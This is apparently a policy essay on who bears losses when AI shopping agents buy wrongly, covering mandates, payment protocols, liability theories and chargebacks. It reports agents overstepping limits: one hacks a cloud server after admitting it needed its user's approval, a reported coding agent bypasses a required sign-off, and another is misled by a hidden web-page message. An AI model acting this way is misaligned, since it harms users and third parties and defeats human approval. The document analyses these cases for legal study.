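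A company can win an argument under the anti-hacking law and still be liable for breach of contract. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a similar argument against LinkedIn under that law, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ ended up with a $500,000 judgment against it, according to Ropes & Gray.

In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If the user is the one who gains access, the user may also be the one who breaks the site's rules. A Lisbon traveller whose agent ignores United's ban on agents could break United's rules without ever having seen its website. A sensible rule would make providers keep their agents away from sites that refuse agents, because providers know which sites those are and travellers mostly don't.

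### Writing the Lisbon mandate

The traveller's sentence, "at most $600, nothing non-refundable without asking me", is enough for a helpful friend. It is too little for a program that will spend money while the traveller sleeps. Goodwin advises providers to record the type of purchase, the limits on amount, seller and time, and how much freedom the agent has where the user gave no instruction. A fuller mandate might look like this:

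| Part | Sample term | Can ordinary software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | One return trip to Lisbon for one adult, out on 5 June and back on 12 June | Yes |
| **Price** | At most $600 in total, including taxes, booking fees and one checked bag | Yes, if the seller lists every charge |
| **Sellers** | Only airlines and travel agencies on an attached list that accept agents; no vouchers or gift cards | Yes |
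| **Refunds** | Full refund to the card until 24 hours before departure, according to the written fare rules | Yes, if the seller supplies the rules as data and they are true |
| **Connections** | One booking for the whole journey, with at least two hours between flights | Yes |
| **Priorities** | Pay up to $100 more to avoid a stop, then choose the lowest price | Yes, for the offers the agent found |
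| **Comfort** | Avoid unpleasant departure times | No |
| **When to ask** | Before buying a non-refundable fare, or if nothing meets these terms; no reply means no purchase | Yes |
| **Expiry** | After one purchase or 48 hours, whichever comes first; the traveller can cancel earlier | Yes |
| **Delegation** | The agent may not pass its power to buy to another agent | Partly |

The priorities need an exchange rate because ranking them alone can produce silly results. If the mandate only ranked "fewest stops" above "lowest price", the agent would buy a $599 direct flight over a $310 one-stop flight. With the $100 rule, it would buy a $520 direct flight over a $450 one-stop flight, but not over a $390 one.

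Even for a simple limit like "under $600", the mandate has to define the total, because an airline may advertise a $560 fare and add $70 for a bag. Once it does, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the total with the limit and refuse the payment if it's too high. This code should run outside the language model, because a hidden message on a web page may trick the model into treating a voucher as a flight, but it can't change the result of the comparison.

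Software can't directly check whether a hotel is "good". A language model can give an opinion, often a useful one, but another model might disagree without either malfunctioning. The user can instead set conditions that software can check, such as an average rating of at least 4.2 from 500 guests, a private bathroom and a location within a kilometre of the conference. A hotel that meets these conditions may still be next to a nightclub. More conditions would help, but users won't write thirty of them for a weekend away. It makes more sense to let the agent use its judgment where a bad choice would cost little or could be reversed, and to require it to ask the user in other cases.

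### Signing and enforcing the mandate

A well-written mandate does little good if only the agent provider has it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. Because the user gave the agent access to a shopping account weeks earlier, the shop receives a valid access token, data that works as a key to that account. The token does not include the instruction not to buy, so the shop has no reason to refuse the purchase.

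Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to make the instruction travel with the order. It relies on digital signatures. A person signs a text with a secret key, usually held on their phone, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this text. In the version Google published in September 2025, the Lisbon purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. **The agent restates the request.** It writes what it understood in plain language and adds structured terms, such as permitted sellers, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires.
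2. **The traveller signs.** If they won't be present for the purchase, they approve this text in advance, and it becomes the Intent Mandate.
3. **The seller makes an exact offer.** The airline lists the flights, the price and the refund conditions, and signs the list so that nobody can change it later.
4. **Someone accepts the offer.** A traveller who is present signs the exact basket, which creates a Cart Mandate. If they are away, the agent accepts under the Intent Mandate, but the seller can insist that the traveller come back and confirm.
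5. **The bank learns that an agent is involved.** A Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the issuing bank with the usual payment request. It indicates that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

The Cart Mandate gives better evidence of consent because the traveller has approved a specific flight and price. The Intent Mandate is more convenient, but a purchase made under it is easier to dispute because the traveller has approved only a description.

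Other methods cover different parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025) mainly helps a shop recognise the agent. Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026 to link the cardholder, the instruction and the purchase in one record. Single-purchase tokens, like those in ChatGPT Wallet, restrict the means of payment.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
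|---|---|---|
| **AP2** | The user approved this description or basket, and the seller offered these terms | Whether the description captured what the user wanted |
| **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** | A recognised agent sent this request to this shop within the last few minutes | What the user told the agent to buy |
| **Mastercard's Verifiable Intent** | This cardholder gave this instruction, and this purchase followed from it | Whether the purchase was a sensible way to carry out the instruction |
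| **Single-purchase token** | The payment stays within the limits set on the token | Whether the goods match the request |

A shop could use several of these together. Visa has separate rules for providers. According to Goodwin's summary, providers must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and keep records.

In Case 4, whether a token's limits protect the traveller depends on when they are set. Stripe's version can restrict a token to one seller, an amount and a period. If the system fixes the permitted sellers when the traveller signs the mandate, the stranger selling vouchers can't collect the $600. If the system creates the token only after the agent has chosen where to buy, the deceived agent will request a token for the stranger.

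Sending the mandate to the seller can also change the legal result. An airline that has received a signed condition reading "refundable fares only" can hardly claim it believed the agent had authority to buy anything else. Under UNCITRAL's Article 8, the airline could reasonably be expected to know that the traveller did not expect a non-refundable ticket. But the mandate also reveals that the traveller will pay up to $600, which a seller would like to know before setting a price. Mastercard's system allows selective disclosure, in which each company sees only the parts it needs. The airline could see the refund condition but not the price limit, which the bank would check.

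American law does not yet require any of this. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct the federal standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. According to Fortune's article, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service.

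### Why a valid signature does not prove good judgment

A signature shows that a particular key approved a particular text. The agent writes the text of AP2's Intent Mandate, so a traveller who skims it on a phone may sign something that misstates their instructions. If the agent turned "nothing non-refundable without asking me" into "refundable preferred" and then bought a non-refundable fare, every later check would pass. The traveller's complaint would also be harder to win, because the airline would have a signed document showing that the traveller permitted the fare.

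A signature also does not make a statement true. If the airline in Case 3 had signed an offer that wrongly listed the fare as refundable, the traveller would have had strong proof of what the airline promised, but its refund system might still have rejected the request.

The ticket in Case 1, with forty minutes to change planes, would also have valid signatures and pass every check. The protocol only compares the purchase with the mandate, and the traveller's original instruction did not mention connections.

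## Choosing who is liable and on what ground

In Cases 1 and 2 the airline can usually keep the fare, because courts would treat the ticket as the traveller's own purchase. The traveller may still recover the loss from someone else, most likely the agent provider. The traveller may get the money back sooner under card rules, but the company that refunds it will want to pass the loss on.

Anyone who makes such a claim needs a legal ground, meaning a reason that courts accept for making one party pay another. Six grounds matter for market agents:

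| Ground | What the claimant must prove | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The other party broke a promise, and this caused a loss that both could have expected | Compensation |
| **Negligence** | The other party owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss | Blame, compensation and some prevention |
| **Strict liability** | The other party's activity or system caused the loss | Compensation, and prevention if that party can reduce the risk |
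| **Product liability** | A defect in a product caused a kind of harm that the rules cover | Compensation and prevention |
| **Employer-style liability** | Someone working under the other party's control wronged the claimant in the course of that work | Compensation |
| **Duty of loyalty** | The other party had to put the claimant's interests first and did not | Prevention and some explanation |

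None of these guarantees a full explanation. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but the company can refund the $600 early to avoid disclosing them.

### Contract and disclaimers

The traveller accepted the provider's terms of use when signing up, so a contract claim is the obvious place to start. If the provider had promised that its agent would never buy a fare the user had ruled out, Case 2 would be easy to decide, and it wouldn't matter how careful the provider had been. But a cautious provider will promise much less.

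*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of such terms, in which a provider warns users that its agent may take unexpected actions and makes them responsible for everything it does. The paper reports discussions among more than twenty people from law firms, universities, government and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group worried that if every company in the chain used such terms, most of the risk would fall on consumers, who have little power to negotiate and may not understand the risk.

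A warning is useful if it gives people something to act on. A provider could tell users that its agent ignores about one in fifty instructions about refunds, and offer a setting that requires approval for every fare. A traveller who then turned the setting off would have made an informed choice. A warning about "unexpected actions" doesn't give users enough information to make that choice. IMDA's group recognised that a general-purpose agent can fail in too many ways to list. Shopping is easier, because a provider can test how often its agent breaks a price limit or a refund condition and publish the result.

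Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, see a larger role for contracts. They rely on the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain freely and cheaply, they will move a risk to whoever can handle it best, whichever legal rule they start from. Providers can't anticipate how people will use their agents and don't want a risk they can't measure. Gabison and Xian would therefore let providers and users divide that risk by contract once lawmakers have clarified who is liable.

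This could work well between businesses. IMDA's group imagined a company that has staff review its agent's purchases weekly and negotiates a right to cancel any purchase within a week. But consumers accept terms on a phone without bargaining over them. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that experiments have not supported the theorem, and that bargaining works poorly when people cannot predict what a system will do.

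Contracts also bind only the people who make them. The traveller has no contract with the model developer, and the airline has none with the traveller's provider. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns businesses that their agreements with AI suppliers do not bind consumers or regulators. The firm adds that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that controlled the agent in practice.

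### Negligence by companies that cannot predict their agents

Negligence requires no contract, so the traveller could in principle sue any company in the chain for it. Some scholars doubt that negligence can work for AI agents, because a company is liable only for harm it could have foreseen and nobody can foresee everything an agent will do. Herbosch replies that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. IMDA's group gives the example of a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined the theft, but it knew that a trading agent could cause financial losses.

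By this test, a wrong purchase by a shopping agent is among the most foreseeable harms. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) questions whether foreseeability should be a condition of liability while agents remain so unpredictable and outsiders know so little about them. Dropping the condition would make little difference in an ordinary case, such as a wrong ticket, because the harm is foreseeable anyway.

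Deciding how much care is enough is harder. Herbosch points out that every AI system makes some errors and that no single score measures a system's quality. An agent that asks its user about every purchase will never buy a forbidden fare, but it will also be nearly useless. A court might compare the agent with a human travel agent, with competing products, or with what the provider could have achieved by spending a little more. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects that some of what passes for reasonable care today will look negligent once the industry has settled standards.

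Courts expect more care from human agents who have special skills, and Kolt sees a danger in applying the same rule to AI agents. A program built only to book travel would then face a higher standard than a general assistant that also books travel. Large companies might avoid building specialist agents and leave them to smaller firms with less money for safety. Courts could avoid this by holding specialist and general agents to the same standard when they book flights.

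Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some would expect them to deal only with general risks, such as invented facts or susceptibility to hostile instructions, because they can't know every use of their models. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over a model's behaviour. Under either view, developers should deal with hostile instructions like the hidden message in Case 4, although the provider could also have blocked that payment with a list of permitted sellers.

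Proving causation is also a problem, because a careless provider can argue that a careful one might have made the same mistake. Suppose its agent gets 20 of 1,000 purchases wrong, and proper testing would have prevented 15 of those errors. The chance that carelessness caused any particular error is then 75%, which satisfies the usual American test of "more likely than not". If testing would have prevented only 8, the chance is 40%, and all 20 users could lose their claims even though carelessness caused 8 of the losses.

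Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical cases, in which some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Each of the 20 users would then receive 40% of the loss. Another option is to make the company prove that its carelessness did not cause the error, which would also give it a reason to keep good logs. Gabison and Xian think courts may go further with very opaque systems and infer carelessness from the harm itself.

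The most serious obstacle for the Lisbon traveller is that courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, whether or not AI is involved. Purely financial loss means lost money without any injury or damage to property, such as a wasted fare. Jake Moffatt could recover from Air Canada because courts make an exception for careless statements on which someone reasonably relies. That exception would help the traveller against the airline in Case 3, but it does little for them in Case 2.

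Other claims, such as fraud, depend on what somebody knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intention could let the companies using them escape liability. They would apply objective standards, which depend on behaviour rather than state of mind. Kolt quotes their view that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin propose a kind of safe harbour, in which a company has a defence if it has done enough to reduce the risk, and courts need not examine each output.

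*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. If the airline's agent in Case 3 lied to make a sale, this approach might support a claim of fraud against the airline. Under an objective standard, the traveller would only have to show that the airline did too little to keep its agent truthful, which seems much easier to prove. If a manager told the agent to lie, the traveller could rely on the manager's intention rather than the agent's.

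### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts have traditionally reserved it for dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the English courts made the reservoir's owner pay without proof of negligence. Some members of IMDA's group compared this to an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others objected to calling agents dangerous. The comparison is weak for a shopping agent. If the agent's provider can prevent most errors cheaply, that is a better reason to make it strictly liable.

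Even under strict liability, someone has to decide whether the purchase was wrong. Case 2 is clear because the mandate excluded the fare. In Case 1 the agent broke no limit, so the traveller and the provider would have to argue whether a short connection is a malfunction or merely a poor choice.

Product liability is the most familiar form of strict liability, but it fits market agents badly. Gabison and Xian explain that software resembles both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy. For services, courts normally ask whether the supplier took reasonable care. Even for products, American courts judge design defects by a reasonableness test. Liability is strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its own design, and most errors by an AI agent would count as design defects. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data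 as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable more often. But American product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss, so this would not help the traveller recover a fare.

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained those employees carefully. An airline that puts an agent on its website is in much the same position as an employer. The comparison is less suitable for a traveller who uses an agent, since it could make a consumer pay for harm the agent does to other people.

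Gabison and Xian also discuss an employer's liability for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. They think an agent that books a holiday needs less supervision than one that designs a public library and orders the materials. A manufacturer that let an untested agent order parts could be liable on this basis even if nobody treated the agent as an employee.

Employers are generally not liable for independent contractors, whom they don't control the way they control employees. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a rule based on control would reward companies for controlling their agents less. Herbosch considers the comparison with employees misplaced altogether. It seems better to keep only the comparison's result, that a business answers for its agent, and to leave out the test of control.

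Suppliers may also become directly liable. According to PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. If other courts extend this theory to sales, the traveller in Case 3 might be able to claim against the company that built the airline's agent.

### Loyalty to the user

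A user can lose money even if the agent makes no mistake, because the agent may serve someone else, for example by favouring a shop that pays the provider a commission. Human agents owe their principals a fiduciary duty, a strict duty to put the principal's interests first. According to Kolt, they may not benefit personally from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

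This duty means the principal doesn't have to rule out every conflict of interest in advance. Few travellers would think to tell an agent not to choose an airline because it pays the agent. Courts can also make a disloyal human agent give up the profit even when the principal can't prove a loss. That remedy would be valuable in an agentic market because people often don't notice when they get a worse deal, as Anthropic found when AI agents traded its employees' belongings for them.

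But a provider may say that it only supplied software and never agreed to act for the user. Kolt also points out that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as bonuses and penalties, don't work on a program that money doesn't motivate. The duty would therefore have to bind the provider. The duty wouldn't help in Case 1, in which the agent had no conflict of interest but chose badly.

Kolt describes more specific rules, which could require agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and to keep information confidential if sharing it would harm the user. Another rule would let a court presume that an agent was disloyal until someone showed how its actions served the user, which would also provide an explanation of those actions. The confidentiality rule would be hard to comply with, since the buyer's agent in Alavi and Nozari's experiment gave away so much through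 its questions.

Loyalty becomes awkward when one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller. Kolt would like agents to respect a wider range of interests than the user's, because an agent that serves only the user may harm other people. But this would be too vague as a legal duty, because a provider whose agent had to balance the traveller's interests against those of the airline and the public could defend almost any purchase. It is easier to enforce a narrow duty to disclose every payment from a seller, ignore such payments when ranking offers, and never use the user's information to help the other side.

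### Alice's agent breaks into a server

IMDA's main example involves harm to people who have no contract with the provider. Company Y supplies a personal assistant agent that operates a computer much as a person would. A user, Alice, stores a document with cloud company Z that contains her phone number and card details, and she gives the agent access to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

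Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the details. The attack causes further downtime and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent had identified this as a high-impact action that required Alice's approval, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

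Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation. To claim negligence, they must first show that somebody owed them a duty of care. The group agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm them. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship, and a duty owed by Y to Z might amount to a duty to the whole world. The claimants could reply that companies release agents for large-scale use and already have to keep them secure, though a court would still have to limit the duty in some way.

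They must then show that someone was careless. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. Y could have tested the agent for the same things, given users ways to supervise it and disclosed the remaining risks. The browser tool worked as designed, so its maker would be at fault only if it should have added safeguards, such as blocking a website known to be harmful. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had given a clear instruction, and the group doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly. Z had taken the usual security measures for its industry.

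The agent's written reasoning is relevant to causation. It suggests that the agent understood Alice's instruction and disregarded it, so better wording from her would not have helped. However, such text does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision, so a court could not safely rely on it alone.

Finally, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable. Hacking is arguably an extreme step for a personal assistant, but some members thought that everyone in the chain already knows agents do unexpected things and could be taken to accept that risk. A real incident the group discussed, similar to what Alice's agent did, makes this view more persuasive. A company's coding agent needed approval from the head of engineering to release a fix, could not reach him because he was off work, and found a way around the approval.

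The group nevertheless thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care, in which case Z and the others would receive nothing.

Under strict liability, they could claim from any one of a defined set of parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. Whoever paid could then recover shares from the others. Dividing the cost might involve a long technical dispute, so the group considered naming one company to pay first, but did not settle on which. Y seems the natural choice because it selected the model and tools, deals with their makers, and is the company Alice knows.

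Some members feared that such liability would have no clear limit, since an agent can spread harm widely. Others worried that users would become careless, or that careful companies would pay just like careless ones. The group discussed capping the amount, covering only consumer cases or high-risk uses, and compensating only people within one or two "hops" of the agent. If Z, the cloud company, is one hop away and the people whose data leaked are two hops away, a one-hop limit would compensate Z but not the victims of identity theft, so a cap on the total seems fairer.

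### Who can prevent a mistake most cheaply

Most failed purchases are simpler than Alice's case because the user already has a relationship with the provider and the price gives a rough idea of the loss. This makes it easier to apply a common principle in the economics of law, that a loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian think this principle favours making AI providers liable, because users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect and can't repair it.

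A hypothetical shopping agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, and each error costs $60. The provider can cut the error rate to 0.5% by spending $0.40 per purchase on tests and checks, or the user can cut it to 0.2% by reviewing each order, which takes $2 worth of their time. The total cost per purchase is the cost of any testing or review plus the error rate times $60.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
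|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2% × $60 = $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Provider | $0.40 | 0.5% × $60 = $0.30 | **$0.70** |
| User | $2.00 | 0.2% × $60 = $0.12 | $2.12 |
| Both | $2.40 | 0.05% × $60 = $0.03 | $2.43 |

The last row assumes that the user's review always catches nine errors in ten. The provider is the cheapest avoider. The user's review prevents more errors, but it costs more than the errors do.

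If the user bears every loss, for instance because of a disclaimer, neither side has a reason to take precautions. The provider saves $0.40 by not taking them, and the user would have to spend $2 to avoid losing $1.08. Herbosch notes that well-informed users would choose better agents, which gives providers a reason to improve. In this example, users would pay $0.40 more to avoid $0.90 in losses, but only if they could find out how often each agent makes mistakes.

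Under negligence, a court that did this calculation would expect the provider to spend the $0.40. The provider would do so to avoid liability, and the user would bear the remaining $0.30. But this works only if users bring claims, and very few people will go to court over $60. If fewer than one in three errors leads to a successful claim, being careless costs the provider less than spending $0.40 per purchase.

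Under strict liability, an even larger share of errors, about 44%, must lead to payment before care is worthwhile for the provider, because a careful provider still pays for the errors that remain. That share may be easier to reach in practice, since a user who doesn't have to prove carelessness can claim a refund through a form in the app.

The best rule changes when mistakes are expensive. The next table shows who takes care and the total cost per purchase if an error costs $60 or $600, assuming that people bring every valid claim.

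| Rule | Error costs $60 | Error costs $600 |
|---|---|---|
| The user bears the loss | Nobody, $1.20 | User, $3.20 |
| The provider is liable for negligence | Provider, $0.70 | Both, $2.70 |
| The provider is strictly liable | Provider, $0.70 | Provider, $3.40 |
| The provider is strictly liable unless the user skipped a reasonable check | Provider, $0.70 | Both, $2.70 |

Once the provider is taking care, the user's review is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $444. Plain strict liability gives the user no reason to review. The last rule provides one, and also addresses the concern in IMDA's group that users would become careless.

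The example also weakens the objection that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. Both pay for their errors, but the careful provider pays $0.30 per purchase and the careless one $1.20. If the provider's checks cost $1 per purchase, however, that would exceed the $0.90 they save, and it would be better to accept the errors and pay refunds.

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. Developers should be strictly liable, but should pay less when a user made an informed choice to take the risk. People and firms that choose to use an agent should be liable to others only for carelessness, but courts should expect more care from those who understand the agent better. An airline knows its own fare rules, so it would have few excuses in Case 3. Herbosch also wants society to bear part of the cost when an AI system benefits people who don't pay for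 it, as with research on new drugs. This is a weak reason to reduce liability for shopping agents, since most of their benefits go to users and sellers, who can pay for them.

Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. Both considerations will often point to the provider. But considering resources could make a rich model developer pay for a provider's badly designed checkout, so resources are a better basis for deciding who pays first than who bears the final loss.

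For consumer purchases, a reasonable default would be for the provider to refund any purchase outside the mandate, up to its price, without proof of carelessness. The provider could then recover the money from whichever company caused the error, and a user who skipped a reasonable check would receive less. Capping the refund at the purchase price addresses most of the concern about open-ended liability. Users would still have to prove fault to recover larger losses, such as the cost of missing a wedding. Businesses could agree on different terms, since they are better able to negotiate.

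### The law in December 2026

The main liability rules now in force don't go that far. Britain is fairly strict about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British airline could therefore not blame its supplier in Case 3. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate consumers.

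The guidance also applies to companies that shop for consumers. In one of its examples, a service's agent finds and recommends the cheapest deals. The results must match what the customer asked for, and the business must be open about how it ranks offers and about its links with suppliers. These requirements resemble part of a duty of loyalty, although the CMA derives them from ordinary consumer law.

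The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the companies refuse. But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, exclude purely financial loss as a basis for a claim. If an agent wiped the traveller's photo library while booking a flight, the directive could apply, but it would not cover a wasted fare.

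The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped more. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did, and national law would have determined which losses counted. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European traveller with a wrong ticket therefore still depends on contract law, consumer law and national negligence rules.

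Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system acted autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law rules out the argument that the tribunal rejected in *Moffatt*, but the claimant still needs one of the ordinary grounds of liability.

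Two bills in Congress would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would cover financial injury and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability, so it could help a buyer whose agent makes a wrong purchase. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, has little to do with shopping. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

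## Who bears the loss under today's payment rules

Few travellers will sue over a wrong $600 ticket. Most will ask their bank to reverse the payment, so banks and card networks, under their own rules, will settle far more of these disputes than courts will.

### How a chargeback works

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it with the bank that issued the card. If the traveller in Case 2 disputes the non-refundable ticket, the $600 loss moves like this:

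1. **The traveller complains to the issuing bank.** The bank files the complaint under a category with its own reason code. So far the traveller carries the loss.
2. **The bank credits the traveller.** The bank now carries the loss.
3. **The bank sends the dispute through the card network.** The airline's bank returns the $600 and takes it from the airline, along with a fee. The airline now carries the loss, unless it has gone out of business, in which case its bank does.
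4. **The airline accepts the dispute or sends evidence against it.** If the evidence is good enough, the airline gets its money back and the traveller may have to pay after all.
5. **The network rules on any remaining disagreement.** The loser also pays fees, which can run to hundreds of dollars, so few $600 disputes get this far.

The agent provider has no part in any of these steps. According to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which fights disputes for merchants, no card rule makes the provider pay. The checkout protocols from OpenAI and Google also keep the seller as the "merchant of record", the company that handles refunds and chargebacks.

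The issuing bank can bear the loss if the traveller claims fraud and the checkout had properly verified the cardholder. Online checkouts usually do this through 3-D Secure, in which the issuing bank checks the buyer's identity. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, agents often fail this check because the bank examines up to 150 pieces of data, such as the buyer's device and typing rhythm, and an agent in a data centre looks suspicious. The bank then sends the cardholder's phone a one-time code that the agent can't read, and the purchase times out.

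Card networks are replacing this check with tokens and passkeys, which let the user approve a purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. A purchase that uses Visa's passkey service can qualify for the same shift of fraud losses to the bank, according to Visa's developer guide, *Intelligent Commerce*. If an agent instead types ordinary card details into a store's page, the store normally bears the loss.

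Merchants also have less evidence when an agent places the order. They usually defend a sale with the customer's device, location and browsing history, but with an agent, the device and location may be those of the agent's provider. The best substitutes are the agent's signed identity, the payment token and the user's mandate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) warns that merchants are likely to use their existing fraud controls to block agents until there is an accepted way to prove authorization.

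A good mandate may not be enough either. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide has a field for the mandate's content or a standard for showing how the agent interpreted it. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes a dispute without a signed mandate as a coin flip and says banks tend to side with the cardholder. Worldpay processes payments for merchants, so it has a reason to stress their difficulties, but a merchant that never saw the traveller's instruction would struggle to argue about it.

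### Three complaints about one ticket

The card system has categories for only two of the three complaints a traveller might make about a ticket.

| Complaint | What the bank has to find out | Category | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"I never authorized this"** | Did the cardholder, or someone with authority, make the payment? | Fraud (Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837) | The issuing bank if the checkout verified the cardholder in an approved way, otherwise the merchant |
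| **"This is not what was described"** | Did the seller deliver what it promised? | Consumer dispute (Visa 13.3, Mastercard 4853) | The merchant, unless it shows that it kept its promise |
| **"My agent chose badly"** | Did the agent follow the user's instruction, and choose sensibly where the instruction was silent? | None | The user, if the other two complaints fail |

The second complaint fits Case 3, in which the airline's own agent described the fare as refundable. Cases 1 and 2 fit the third complaint, because the airline sold what it advertised and the card was valid. To answer that complaint, someone has to compare the ticket with what the traveller told the agent, and the bank and the airline may never have seen those instructions. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* makes the same point about a ticket with an unusable connection.

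The bank chooses a category based on what the cardholder tells it, so the traveller has a reason to present the third complaint as one of the others. Someone who says "I didn't authorize this" may have more success than someone who says "my agent ignored me" about the same purchase. Worldpay also expects dishonest customers to blame the agent for purchases they wanted at the time. A separate category for agents' mistakes would at least let honest customers describe what happened.

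### Debit cards, credit cards and bank transfers in the United States

American law gives consumers different rights depending on whether the agent pays from a bank account or with a credit card. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's account, including debit-card purchases. It limits a consumer's losses from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, but they can lose more if they report it later. A transfer is unauthorized if somebody else made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

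Regulation E makes an exception for a person the consumer gave the card or code to. Its official commentary applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who then spends more than they were supposed to. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If the same rule applies to an agent, a traveller who pays by debit card can't use Regulation E to recover the forbidden fare in Case 2.

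Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. An agent that ignores its instructions may still have apparent authority, so here too the traveller would probably fail to show that the charge was unauthorized.

But Regulation Z also lets a consumer dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this gives consumers more room to get out of an agent's purchase, at the merchant's expense. The right does not cover complaints about the quality of something the consumer accepted, and the airline in Case 2 will deliver the flight as agreed. The right would help a consumer if a seller's agent promised a checked bag that the ticket did not include.

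Businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws, governs their payment orders and wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must usually pay even for an order it did not authorize. A manufacturer whose agent can send wire transfers should therefore negotiate payment limits with its bank before giving the agent access.

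Lawyers disagree about how much of this remains open. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between users and banks, since anyone who hands over credentials is liable for the transactions that follow. FBT Gibbons sees a gap in Regulation E, which classifies transfers only as authorized or unauthorized. The firm's example is an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. Goodwin is probably right about how a bank would decide today, given the commentary on family members and co-workers, but that doesn't mean regulators have considered agents and chosen this result.

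The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for both regulations, needs to answer at least three questions. These include whether a user who approves a token for a single purchase has handed over access in the same way as someone who shares a debit card, and how a user can withdraw one agent's authority without cancelling the card.

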